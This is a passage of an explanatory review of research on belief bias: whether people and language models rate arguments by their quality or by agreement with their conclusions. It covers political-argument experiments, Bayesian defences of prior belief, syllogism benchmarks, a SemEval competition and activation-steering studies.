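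The weight *q* is how much a rater's rating of an argument rises with the experts' rating, among arguments whose conclusions she believes equally. The weight *b* is how much her rating rises with her belief in the conclusion, among arguments the experts rate equally. The two weights can be compared directly if all the variables are on the same scale. A fair rater has a high *q* and a *b* of zero, and these are reversed for someone who grades only the conclusion.

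Unlike the C-score, this method takes the participant's own opinion into account and gives a negative *q* to anyone who consistently prefers bad arguments. But it depends on the experts being right. It also fails if quality and belief are strongly correlated in the arguments a participant sees. If she rejects the conclusion of every weak argument, it is impossible to determine from her ratings whether she rated those arguments low because they were weak or because she disagreed with their conclusions.

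According to the summary by Deans-Browne and colleagues, participants' beliefs predicted their ratings more strongly than the experts' ratings did. Valerie Thompson and Jonathan Evans found the same pattern in a 2012 study. This is close to the view that raters mostly grade the conclusion.

*Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* (Stanovich and Toplak, 2023) looks back on 25 years of work with a questionnaire that asks, for example, whether people should consider evidence against their beliefs. People who scored higher were moderately better at evaluating arguments, even after the researchers allowed for differences in cognitive ability. But the scores don't predict who avoids myside bias, although the questionnaire seems to ask about almost exactly that. The size of the bias also has very little to do with intelligence, according to *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence*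 (Stanovich, West and Toplak, 2013), which reviews many kinds of experiment.

These findings are compatible because *q* and *b* are separate weights. A clever rater can be better than others at telling good arguments from bad ones and still give her own side the same bonus they give theirs. This counts against expecting the bias to disappear as reasoners become more capable, though a result about differences between people may not hold for differences between language models.

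### Everyday political arguments

The most direct evidence comes from Deans-Browne and Singmann (2025), *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*. They ran three experiments with online participants, using longer arguments like those on social media. The abortion experiment described earlier comes from the same line of research and uses the same task.

*People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025), an article about the research on the news site PsyPost, describes how the two researchers made the arguments. Good arguments gave statistical or causal evidence, such as a comparison of gun homicide rates in the United States with those in other rich countries. Bad ones restated the claim or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition. Before the first two experiments, 49 other people compared the arguments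 side by side to check that the good ones seemed better. Most of them were Democrats, which is a small worry when the topics include gun control and abortion.

In the first experiment, participants could tell good arguments from bad, but belief had roughly three times as large an effect on their ratings as quality did. The procedure could have encouraged this, because people who are asked for their opinion on abortion and then shown an argument about it may assume that their opinion is supposed to matter. So in the second experiment, half the participants graded the arguments before stating their beliefs. The order made no apparent difference. The result also held even though participants in this experiment were considerably less educated than those in the first.

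The third experiment had nearly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. It replaced the assorted bad arguments with appeals to authority and with arguments that contradicted themselves by giving evidence for the conclusion, then evidence against it, then more evidence for it. To the researchers' surprise, participants graded the self-contradictory arguments higher than the appeals to authority.

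On each topic, the left-leaning and right-leaning versions of the self-contradictory argument used essentially the same sentences in a different order but drew opposite conclusions. Both left-leaning and right-leaning participants gave higher grades to the version whose conclusion matched their own politics. Hedrih takes this to confirm that prior beliefs, not the argument, determined the ratings.

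This is the best single piece of evidence for the view, but it doesn't quite prove that people ignored the reasons. Suppose a text contains the claims that abortion protects women's bodily autonomy and that it treats human lives as disposable. Someone who thinks autonomy matters more will think these claims support legal abortion better than they support a ban. She could read every word, ask only how well the evidence supports the conclusion, and still prefer the version whose conclusion she agrees with. The check does rule out the possibility that one side's texts happened to contain better material, but it doesn't show whether belief affects the grade directly or through the weight people give to each reason.

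A related problem with all the political experiments is that the researchers measured beliefs instead of assigning them. The good arguments came from public debate, so some participants had probably heard them before. A participant may support legal abortion partly because she has long found the argument from bodily autonomy convincing, in which case her high opinion of the argument produced the belief and not the other way round. A much better test would be to change people's beliefs directly and see whether their ratings change too, which Calvin Deans-Browne told PsyPost is the next step.

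### Looking for the mechanism in memory

Later in 2025, the same laboratory tried to find out why agreement raises the grade. In *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments*, Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025) offered a plausible explanation. An argument that readers agree with may remind them of other things they know in its favour, and they may then give it credit for evidence it doesn't contain. If so, they should later be better at recognising sentences they had read and agreed with, and also more likely to "recognise" sentences they agree with that were never there.

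The experiment had 112 American participants. Each graded four good and four self-contradictory arguments on the usual six-point scale, and was told to judge how well the evidence supported the conclusion. Good arguments scored 0.68 points higher than self-contradictory ones. Each step up the seven-point belief scale added 0.20 points, so the firmest believers gave grades about 1.2 points higher than the firmest disbelievers. Participants then took a surprise memory test, in which they saw ten sentences for each argument and said how sure they were that they had read each one.

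People remembered fairly well, rating old sentences 1.45 points above new ones on a six-point scale of confidence. But agreeing with a sentence had no consistent effect on whether they thought they had seen it. The effect was small for the self-contradictory arguments, 0.24 points from one end of the belief scale to the other, and absent for the good ones. Since belief raised the grades of both kinds of argument, false memories of supporting evidence can't be the general explanation. The researchers suspect that belief raises grades partly because people update rationally and partly because, when an argument confuses them, they answer an easier question, such as whether they believe the conclusion.

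In both the memory experiment and the 2024 one, the gap between the grades for good and bad arguments was about the same whether or not participants agreed with the conclusion. If opponents were looking harder for real defects, we would expect them to find more than supporters did, which would make the gap wider among opponents. It wasn't detectably wider. This fits Edwards and Smith's model only if the extra scrutiny mostly turns up objections to the conclusion, which count against good and bad arguments alike. The same pattern would appear if participants based their grades directly on whether they believed the conclusion. Neither experiment timed participants' reading, so we don't yet know which explanation is right.

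### How the materials set the ratio

The size of the quality effect depends on how bad the researchers chose to make the bad arguments, so the claim that belief matters three times as much as quality doesn't describe a fixed ratio in human judgment. The results from the two smaller experiments show how much that choice matters.

| Experiment | Bad arguments | Quality effect | Belief effect, end to end | Ratio |
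|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, 152 people | Appeals to authority | 1.45 | 1.95 | 1.3 |
| 2024, 152 people | Self-contradictory | 0.79 | 1.95 | 2.5 |
| 2025 memory study, 112 people | Self-contradictory | 0.68 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

The first two rows describe the same participants in the same session. The ratio nearly doubles only because they found one kind of bad argument less bad than the other. If the researchers had included arguments with no relevant premises, quality might well have had a larger effect than agreement with the conclusion.

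The size of the belief effect also depends on which positions are compared, and this one compares the two ends of the scale. If each step counts about equally, two people in the 2024 experiment who stood one step on either side of the midpoint would differ in their grades by around 0.65 points, less than either quality effect in that experiment. For belief to outweigh the difference between a good argument and an appeal to authority, two people would have to be at least five steps apart, with one at an end of the scale and the other at or next to the opposite end. The claim that raters mostly grade the conclusion is therefore true of firm partisans reading arguments of moderately different quality, but not of readers with mild views.

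Deans-Browne told PsyPost that he didn't want people to conclude that offering good evidence is fruitless, and his data support this. In the 2024 experiment, even firm opponents of a conclusion rated a good argument for it well over a point higher than an appeal to authority. The difference was about the same among firm supporters.

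## The view that counting prior belief can be rational

It can be rational to grade an argument higher because one already believes its conclusion. Suppose a physicist receives a neatly written argument that a new engine produces more energy than it uses. She can be confident that it contains an error before she finds one, because what she knows about energy counts against the conclusion. Arguments for false conclusions usually contain a false premise, a faulty method or a slip in the reasoning. Defenders of this view think that participants in experiments on bias often reason like the physicist, and that researchers have mistaken this for unfairness.

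### Scientists judging telepathy research

Jonathan Koehler studied how scientists' prior beliefs affect their judgments of evidence in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (1993). According to MacCoun's *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* (1998), Koehler gave participants weak or strong beliefs about two fictitious issues, then showed them research of high or low quality. They rated the research more favourably when it agreed with their beliefs, and the effect was larger when those beliefs were strong. The beliefs must have come before the participants' judgments of the research, whereas in the political experiments people might have formed their beliefs because they liked an argument. Koehler's participants also had little reason to want their beliefs to be true.

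Koehler's second study used a real dispute. The blog post *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013) explains that he mailed a description of an invented telepathy experiment to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics. In such experiments, a receiver under mild sensory deprivation tries to pick up an image that a sender elsewhere is looking at. Koehler varied the result and the quality of the method, for example how well the experimenters had separated the sender from the receiver. Both groups rated the experiment higher when its result matched their beliefs. The sceptics did so somewhat more, but the difference between the groups was only marginally significant, and only 30% of the sceptics replied, or about ten for each version.

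Even a real difference would not show that the sceptics were less reasonable. They may simply have been more certain that telepathy is impossible than the parapsychologists were that it exists. MacCoun, citing Koehler, explains that on a Bayesian view a judgment is defensible as long as the person estimates the strength of the evidence soundly and combines it consistently with her prior belief. (He adds that philosophers and statisticians still disagree about whether personal beliefs belong in the calculation at all.)

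### Argument strength as a matter of probability

Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, extended the Bayesian view to explain what makes everyday arguments strong. They treat an argument as a claim and the evidence for it. Bayes' theorem then determines how much the evidence should change someone's belief in the claim. The theorem is easiest to use with odds. A claim with a probability of 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1.

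odds after the argument = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true / chance of the evidence if it is false)

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. Evidence that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false triples the odds, and evidence that is equally likely either way leaves them unchanged.

Hahn and Oaksford applied this to three supposed fallacies: arguments from ignorance, circular arguments and slippery slopes. In *Argument Content and Argument Source*, Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009) give the example of arguing that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't. This has the same form as arguing that a drug is safe because fifty studies found no side effects. The drug argument is much better because fifty studies would probably have found any serious side effect, whereas nobody would have disproved ghosts even if there were none.

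Hahn and colleagues also tested whether people weigh an argument's source as they should under the theory. They gave 97 sixth-form students in Wales short dialogues. In one, a man says that a drug is safe because he has read about experiments that found no side effects. Some versions mentioned one experiment and others fifty, and his source was either the journal *Science* or a circular email. The students rated how convinced his listener should be. Both more evidence and a better source raised the ratings, and the two together raised them by more than the sum of their separate effects. The theory predicts this because impressive evidence should persuade people little if its source may have made it up. The extra effect was weak compared with the separate ones, so the students followed the theory only roughly.

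### Judging a source by its conclusion

What a source says is often the best clue to whether it is reliable. Suppose a listener gives a claim a probability of 0.9 and then hears a stranger argue for or against it. The listener thinks the stranger is equally likely to be reliable, arguing for the correct side 90% of the time, or to have picked his side by tossing a coin.

| | Stranger argues for the claim | Stranger argues against it |
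|---|---|---|
| He is reliable | 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.41 | 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.09 |
| He tossed a coin | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| Total | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Chance that he is reliable | 0.41 / 0.66 = 0.62 | 0.09 / 0.34 = 0.26 |

A reliable stranger argues for the claim if it is true and he gets it right, or if it is false and he gets it wrong, which is why the top row adds two products. The listener should raise her estimate that a stranger is reliable from 0.50 to 0.62 if he argues for the claim, and lower it to 0.26 if he argues against it. She should therefore trust two strangers differently even if their arguments are equally well made and she has no wish to believe either conclusion. A listener who gave the claim a probability of only 0.1 would swap the two estimates, and one who gave it 0.5 would leave both at 0.50.

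Hahn and Harris (2014) use this kind of reasoning to defend the participants in Lord and colleagues' death penalty experiment. The participants had only reports of the studies. Hahn and Harris argue that if supporters and opponents of the death penalty can reasonably disagree about which sources are reliable, they can also reasonably disagree about how much weight the evidence deserves. Critics of the participants assume instead that equally good evidence for and against a claim should carry equal weight for everyone.

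They add that judging sources in this way does not necessarily make people less accurate in the long run. In a simulation by the philosopher Erik Olsson, Bayesian agents learned from the world and from one another, and judged each other's reliability by what they said. Some agents ended up believing a falsehood and distrusting everyone who disagreed, but most converged on the truth. The agents could check claims against the world, however, so the result is less reassuring about people whose only evidence is what others tell them.

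### Telling motive from belief

If prior belief can produce ratings that look biased, those ratings don't show that people were defending a conclusion they wanted to be true. This problem affects research on motivated numeracy, the idea that people who are good with numbers use that skill to protect their political views. In 2013 Dan Kahan and colleagues gave about 1,100 Americans a small table of results and asked what it showed. In one version, 223 patients who used a new skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 who did not use it got better and 21 got worse. Only 75% of the patients who used the cream improved, compared with 84% of those who didn't, but someone who looks only at the large number of recoveries could conclude that the cream works.

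Other participants saw the same numbers in a table about crime in cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. The researchers swapped the labels for some participants, so the numbers favoured the opposite conclusion. More numerate participants did better on the skin cream problem. On the gun problem, they did much better only when the correct answer suited their politics, so the most numerate participants were the most divided.

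Kahan, whose Cultural Cognition Project studies how group values affect disputes over risk and policy, thinks people give evidence the weight that suits the groups they identify with. He distinguishes this from giving it the weight that suits their existing beliefs, but those beliefs could produce the same results. Suppose a numerate person believes that gun bans reduce crime. If a glance at the table suggests that they do, she has no reason to look again. If it suggests the opposite, she suspects a mistake and works out the percentages. Someone who can't work out percentages gains less from suspicion, so the numerate participants would be more divided even if nobody cared about their group.

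*Effect of incentives on motivated numeracy amidst COVID-19* tested paying people for correct answers about data on mask mandates. Such payments do not easily separate the two explanations. They might stop people from giving answers they know to be wrong, but they would also encourage people to check the numbers, whether their first answer came from loyalty or honest belief.

The same difficulty arises outside politics. MacCoun describes a 1992 experiment in which Peter Ditto and David Lopez gave students a medical test for a fictitious and potentially dangerous enzyme. Students who tested positive were more than twice as likely as the others to repeat the test. They also rated the disease as less serious and more common, which MacCoun takes as evidence of a defensive motive. But a student who feels well and tests positive has learned of a case without noticeable symptoms, which is some reason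 to think the disease is common and mild.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that two standard designs often fail to isolate motives. In one, researchers describe identical methods as reaching either a welcome or an unwelcome result, which also changes how plausible the study seems. In the other, they attribute identical information to a political friend or an opponent, which also changes how far readers trust it. Tappin and colleagues recommend designs that better isolate the motive. Ideally, such a design would change what a participant wants to be true without changing what she has reason to believe.

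*Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) describes a 2024 experiment by Michael Thaler that comes close to this. Thaler asked participants for an estimate that they thought was as likely to be too high as too low. They then received a message, which might be wrong, that the true answer was above or below their estimate. In terms of the stranger example, these participants gave the claim a probability of 0.5, so neither message was a reason to trust its source more. They still tended to trust messages that moved their beliefs in the direction they wanted. Prior belief can't explain that result, so wishes sometimes affect how people judge a source.

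Little and Nunnari's own test varies the order in which people learn things. Order doesn't affect a Bayesian's final belief, but a motive can distort how someone reads the evidence only if she has it before she reads. In their first experiment, people read reasons for or against real American ballot propositions, and learned either before or afterwards which party's members had endorsed them. As in earlier research, participants found reasons that fitted their prior beliefs more persuasive. But an endorsement from their own party had no more influence when they learned of it before reading than when they learned of it afterwards, which suggests that party loyalty had not distorted how they read the reasons.

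In the second experiment, participants were randomly assigned to argue for or against a proposition. Among those who learned their side only after reading the information, people arguing in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the proposition than people arguing against it. The difference was nearly 12% among those who knew their side beforehand. Motive therefore seems to matter more when people have to argue a case than when they only evaluate one. This supports the Bayesian explanation of the rating experiments, though party loyalty may have been weak in the first experiment because all the propositions had supporters in both parties. These findings may not apply to AI, since *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) found that language models did not reproduce the human results of four political experiments.

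### Where the defence stops

Hahn and Harris say that their focus is "on whether people are rational, not on whether people are nice", and they accept that impartiality is a separate issue. Their defence works when someone has to judge whether a conclusion is true or a source is reliable, but many experiments on bias give participants a different task.

This view doesn't excuse people who mark valid arguments as invalid. The Plymouth students who rejected the valid argument about cigarettes were right that its conclusion, that some cigarettes are not addictive, is false. But its premise that no addictive things are cheap is also false, and their task was to assume the premises were true.

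An absurd conclusion can still be evidence of bad logic. If an argument starts from premises that everyone knows to be true and concludes that 1 equals 2, a reader can tell that one of its steps is invalid without finding which one. If the premises may be false, she can't tell this from the conclusion alone.

Kahan's question about the table has a correct answer too. A reader may have good reasons to distrust a study of gun bans, but 75% is less than 84% whatever she thinks about guns. If an honest prior belief leads her to get this wrong, she has still made an error, though not a motivated one.

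Checking unwelcome arguments more closely is easier to defend, because the extra effort can find real mistakes. MacCoun describes a 1977 study in which Michael Mahoney asked experts in behaviour modification to review versions of a paper with the same method but different results. Reviewers who disliked the results were more likely to notice a mistake Mahoney had made by accident. The extra scrutiny improved some reviews, but the mistake was more likely to get past reviewers who liked the results.

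A person may also want more proof of one conclusion than another because wrongly accepting it would do more harm. In MacCoun's formula, the person should accept a conclusion only if its probability is at least the harm of wrongly accepting it divided by the sum of the harms of wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting it. If approving a dangerous drug is nine times as bad as rejecting a safe one, a regulator should approve a drug only if they are at least 90% sure that it is safe. But MacCoun points out that this justifies different verdicts, not different estimates of how strong the evidence is.

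### Counting the same belief twice

Even when prior belief should count, it should count only once. In the stranger example, the chance of hearing an argument against the claim is 0.3 if the claim is true (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) and 0.7 if it is false (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5). The listener should therefore multiply her prior odds of 9 to 1 by 3/7, which gives odds of about 3.9 to 1, or a probability of 0.79.

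Now suppose she writes down 0.79 as her rating of the argument, and someone later combines it with the original 0.9 as if it were fresh evidence. Multiplying the odds, 9 and 3.9, gives about 35 to 1, or a probability of 0.97. An argument against the claim has raised confidence in it from 0.90 to 0.97, because this calculation counts the prior belief twice.

Trust in the source can lead to the same mistake in a way that is harder to notice. The figures of 0.3 and 0.7 don't depend on what the listener believed about the claim, so someone who gave the claim a probability of 0.1 should also multiply her odds by 3/7. Both figures already allow for the possibility that the stranger tossed a coin. The listener is right to lower her trust in him to 0.26 after hearing his argument, but she must not use that lower figure to discount the same argument again.

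If both listeners make this mistake, their beliefs move further apart. Suppose each hears one argument for the claim and one against it, from different strangers. The arguments should cancel out and leave the listeners at 0.90 and 0.10. If they weigh each argument by their revised trust in its source, they end up at about 0.95 and 0.05. Lord and colleagues, quoted by MacCoun, made a similar complaint. They faulted their participants less for reading the evidence in a biased way than for using it to strengthen the belief that had justified the biased reading.

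This is a problem for Hahn and Harris's defense of those participants. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty could reasonably come to trust different researchers after reading the two studies, but it doesn't follow that the studies should have carried different weight for them. In Hahn and colleagues' 2009 model, the weight of a report depends on how far the reader trusted its source beforehand, not on whether she already believed the claim. Readers could still weigh the studies differently if they had earlier reasons to distrust researchers on one side. They could also apply their revised trust to the same researcher's work on a different subject.

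Hahn and Harris also suggest that polarization may improve accuracy on average, because whichever side is right moves closer to the truth. In the stranger example, however, polarization makes the listeners less accurate on average. This is true by a common measure of inaccuracy that Hahn and Harris discuss, the squared difference between the probability someone gives a claim and its truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The two listeners' average penalty rises from 0.41 at 0.90 and 0.10 to 0.45 at 0.95 and 0.05, because the penalty for the listener who is wrong increases by more than the other's decreases.

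### The question and the prior belief

On the Bayesian view, anyone testing a rater's fairness has to state exactly what the rater should judge, because belief in the conclusion is relevant to some questions and not to others.

| Question for the rater | Should her belief in the conclusion count? |
|---|---|
| Would the conclusion follow if the premises were true? | No |
| How much more likely is this evidence if the conclusion is true than if it is false? | No |
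| How reliable is the source? | Yes |
| How likely is the conclusion now? | Yes |

Someone asked only how good an argument is could be answering any of these questions. In the memory experiment by Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues, participants had to rate specifically how well the evidence supported the conclusion. The researchers, citing Hahn and Oaksford, say that an effect of prior belief on such ratings is not necessarily irrational. Participants may indeed have known different things about the evidence, but believing the conclusion is not in itself a reason to say that the evidence supports it well.

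The tester also has to record what the rater believed before reading the argument. Suppose two people give a claim probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10, then read the same argument against it and lower them to 0.79 and 0.05. Both multiplied their odds by about 3/7, so they gave the argument the same weight. From the final probabilities alone, the first person would seem to have ignored it.

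## The view that the bias fades as models improve

Optimists think belief bias comes from limited reasoning. A reasoner who can't work through an argument, or doesn't bother to, falls back on whether the conclusion sounds right, so they expect models to show less of the bias as they get better at reasoning. Logic problems are the most favourable test of this view, because their answers are beyond dispute and prior belief shouldn't count. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) reports that earlier research found language models, like people, favoured believable conclusions when judging whether syllogisms were valid. Researchers call this a content effect and measure it by how much believability changes a model's accuracy.

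### Fourteen models on 160 syllogisms

In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026) tested 14 models from eight organisations. They took 40 ordinary syllogisms and made three more versions of each by switching the premises, replacing the nouns with invented words such as "blargs" and "zimons", or doing both. The models had to say whether each conclusion followed. The researchers defined belief bias as a model's accuracy when logic and believability agree minus its accuracy when they conflict.

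Twelve of the 14 models did better when logic and believability agreed, and the average bias was 10.8 points. The four most accurate models had biases below 2 points, while the largest bias was 46.9 points.

These results exaggerate the bias of some weaker models. The researchers counted conclusions about blargs as unbelievable, although blargs are made up and nobody has prior beliefs about them. As a result, 64 of the 82 syllogisms on which logic and belief supposedly agree are invalid, and 58 of the 78 on which they conflict are valid. A model that called every argument invalid would get 78% of the first group right and 26% of the second, an apparent bias of 52 points. Llama 3.2 3B came close to this, accepting only 16% of the valid arguments.

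The last column of this table gives the estimated bias each model would have shown if believability had not affected its judgments, based on how often it accepted valid and invalid arguments overall.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Valid arguments accepted (%) | Measured bias | Expected without belief bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6 | 99.1 | +0.9 | +0.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.5 | 99.0 | +0.8 | +0.5 |
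| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.3 | 98.6 | +1.4 | +0.7 |
| GLM-4.6 | 99.0 | 97.8 | +1.9 | +1.2 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 96.0 | 94.5 | +7.5 | +1.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95.8 | 91.6 | +7.9 | +4.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 88.9 | 86.5 | +12.5 | +2.4 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Instruct | 79.4 | 88.9 | -7.9 | -9.5 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 72.7 | 42.8 | +28.0 | +29.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.8 | 46.7 | +31.6 | +23.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.4 | 93.1 | -13.7 | -24.6 |
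| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.3 | 50.7 | +12.9 | +13.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.2 | 16.2 | +46.9 | +42.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 51.9 | 41.9 | +20.8 | +9.9 |

The expected figures average about 7 points, so nearly two thirds of the average bias comes from models leaning towards one answer, whatever the conclusion. This accounts for the strongest apparent evidence against the optimists' view, the 28-point bias of Qwen3-Next Thinking, a model designed to reason before it answers. It wrongly rejected more than half of the valid arguments, but apparently not because of their conclusions. Gemma 3 27B favours believable conclusions by about 11 points once we adjust for its tendency to call arguments valid, though without that adjustment it seems to have the opposite of belief bias.

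Better models still show less bias after the adjustment. The four best models exceed their expected figures by less than a point, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Llama 3.2 1B exceed theirs by 10 or 11 points. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because GPT-OSS-20B has less than a third as many parameters as Llama 3.3 70B.

However, a model that gets 99.6% of problems right makes too few mistakes for believability to influence many of them. The best models may have stopped favouring believable conclusions, or they may never need to guess on problems this easy.

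### A competition to remove content effects

In early 2026, SemEval, a yearly series of shared challenges in language processing, asked teams to build systems that judge whether syllogisms are valid without being swayed by their content. In one example, the premises are that not all canines are fish and that no fish are mammals, and the conclusion is that every canine is a mammal. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises. The organisers supplied 960 English syllogisms for training, split almost equally between valid and invalid and between believable and unbelievable. The main English test contained another 191.

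Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, set out the formula that decided the ranking:

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

The content effect here is the average of four gaps in accuracy, ignoring their direction. Two gaps compare believable with unbelievable conclusions, one among valid arguments and one among invalid ones. The other two compare valid with invalid arguments, so they reflect a general tendency to favour one answer, which is unrelated to belief.

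Two teams that scored a perfect 100 used similar methods. Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026), in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each syllogism in a standard form such as "All B are A", and then a simple program checked whether the argument was valid. Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, also used a language model to help extract the form, then looked it up in a table of the 24 valid forms. When Muhamad and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Flash directly whether the arguments were valid, it got 98.4% right, but its content effect of 2.1 reduced its score to about 46.

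That score makes the model look far more biased than it was. With about 48 test syllogisms in each of the four groups, a single mistake produces a content effect of about 1 and cuts the score from 100 to 58. Kartáč and colleagues also worked out how large a content effect to expect from a model with no bias at all, which is equally accurate in all four groups but makes random mistakes:

expected content effect ≈ 200 × √(a(1 − a) / (πN))

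Here *a* is the model's accuracy as a proportion and *N* is the number of syllogisms in each group. For a model as accurate as Gemini 3 Flash, the formula gives 2.0, almost exactly what Muhamad and colleagues measured. Kartáč and colleagues found that only four entries in the main English test had content effects that differed significantly from an unbiased model's. The competition therefore supports the view that the bias fades more than its scores suggest, although a test this small could miss a slight bias.

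Smaller models needed more help. Qwen3 4B Thinking by itself got 84% right on 500 of the training syllogisms, with a content effect of 14.7. When Kartáč and colleagues used it only to translate the sentences into logical notation and used a theorem prover for the verdict, accuracy rose to 96% and the content effect fell to 2.3. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, still used the language model for the verdict but trained it on arguments with abstract placeholders in place of real-world terms. Their version of Qwen2.5-7B reached 96.3% in the English task.

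Content can still influence the verdict when a program gives it, because a language model must first translate the argument. In *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026) had five combinations of model and prompt vote on each syllogism, using Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-32B. A logic solver settled votes that split three to two. The solver overruled the majority 30 times and was wrong in 11 of those cases, each time because a language model had mistranslated a valid argument. For example, the premise that there are no humans that are not made of glass became a premise that no humans are made of glass. Eight of the 11 arguments had unbelievable content, which may have made them harder to translate, though the sample is too small to be sure.

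### How models represent validity and plausibility

Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for the source of content effects inside ten open models from the Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which represents the text as a long list of numbers. The researchers recorded these numbers just before a model judged a syllogism. They averaged the numbers over the arguments the model called valid and subtracted the average over those it called invalid. The result is a direction from "invalid" to "valid". They found a direction for plausibility in the same way, by asking the models whether conclusions presented on their own were true or false.

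The two directions overlapped considerably. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.48 and 0.64 in Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the two models the researchers studied most closely. Both tasks required a choice between two labels, but that doesn't fully explain the overlap, because the directions for two other tasks of that kind had similarities of between -0.17 and 0.13 with the validity direction.

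To test whether the overlap affects the models' answers, the researchers added one direction to the models' internal numbers, or subtracted it, while the models worked on the other task. In some of the later layers, the plausibility direction reversed most verdicts about validity. The validity direction likewise changed the models' answers about whether statements were true. Models with more overlap also tended to have larger content effects. This is good evidence that the two judgments share some internal processing, and that the shared part influences the verdict.

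The models were much less biased when they wrote out their reasoning. Without it, Qwen2.5-32B recognised every valid argument with a plausible conclusion but only 61% of valid arguments with implausible ones. Step-by-step reasoning reduced its content effect from 0.35 to 0.10, on a scale where 1 means that plausibility entirely determines the verdict, and reduced Qwen3-14B's from 0.21 to 0.01. But it did not significantly reduce the overlap between the validity and plausibility directions across the ten models. The models apparently still tend to confuse validity with plausibility, and written steps give them something better to rely on. A judge that answers immediately may therefore be much more biased than the same model when it reasons first.

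The researchers also tried to remove the bias without written reasoning. They took the average internal numbers for the validity task, subtracted those for the plausibility task, and added one and a half times the difference at a single layer. Qwen2.5-32B's content effect dropped from 0.35 to 0.07. Its accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%, so it still made nearly as many mistakes, but the mistakes were no longer mainly on arguments where logic and plausibility conflict.

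Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the overlap comes from the training data. People who write out valid arguments usually start from true premises, so the data contains few valid arguments for false conclusions. If they are right, the models have learned the physicist's rule that a false conclusion is a sign of a bad argument. That rule works well for most of what people write but fails on syllogisms designed to break it.

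### Motivated reasoning without a motive

A model could judge syllogisms perfectly and still defend a side in politics. Pate and colleagues looked for this kind of motivated reasoning by repeating four American experiments, originally with 8,558 participants, on ten models:

- GPT-4o mini and o3-mini from OpenAI
- Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google
- Claude 3 Haiku and Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic
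- Mixtral 8x7B and Mistral Small 4 from Mistral
- Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B from Alibaba

Participants in the experiments gave opinions on policies and technologies such as oil drilling and fracking. The experiments varied what participants knew about the parties' positions, or encouraged them to think about their party or to be accurate. In one experiment, expecting to have to justify their party affiliation later made participants agree with their party more. If the models reasoned as people do, their support for a policy should have risen and fallen in the same conditions. Pate and colleagues found no strong correlation between any model's answers and the human results.

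That is weaker evidence of fairness than it may seem. The models often declined to answer, and only GPT-4o mini, o3-mini and Qwen2.5-7B responded often enough to be included in all four comparisons. Claude Haiku 4.5 did not respond often enough for any. A model without a party also has no loyalty for a reminder to strengthen, so its failure to react is weak evidence of how it treats arguments against opinions it does hold.

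In two of the experiments, people and models also rated arguments for and against a policy. People's ratings closely followed support for the policy across conditions, with correlations of 0.79 and 0.90. The models' correlations were lower, from 0.38 to 0.77 in one experiment and from 0.19 to 0.66 in the other. Pate and colleagues see the difference as a sign that the models are less consistent. It could also mean that the models are fairer, since ratings would also follow support closely if raters judged arguments by whether they agreed with the conclusion. The correlations alone don't show which explanation is right, because people may also support a policy more after reading a better argument for it.

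Giving a model an identity may change the result. Pate and colleagues contrast their findings with a 2025 paper, *Persona-assigned large language models exhibit human-like motivated reasoning*, in which Saloni Dash and colleagues gave models traits such as a political affiliation or gender. But when Pate and colleagues gave some of their models demographic profiles for the experiment on fracking and carbon nanotubes, the answers still did not match the human ones. The two papers studied different tasks, so personas may produce motivated reasoning in some settings and not others.

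Even when a persona produces the bias, the model may only be imitating the kind of person described. Such imitation can extend beyond political opinions. *Bias Runs Deep* (2023) reports that models scored 33% lower on average when they answered reasoning questions as a physically disabled person than as an able-bodied one. A wish to reach a particular conclusion would not explain that drop. The cause may matter less to developers than the remedy, which is to avoid giving a judge a partisan identity.

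### Whether longer reasoning helps

If the bias comes from hasty judgment, having a model reason longer before it answers should reduce it. The syllogism experiments by Bertolazzi and colleagues support this, but other results are less encouraging.

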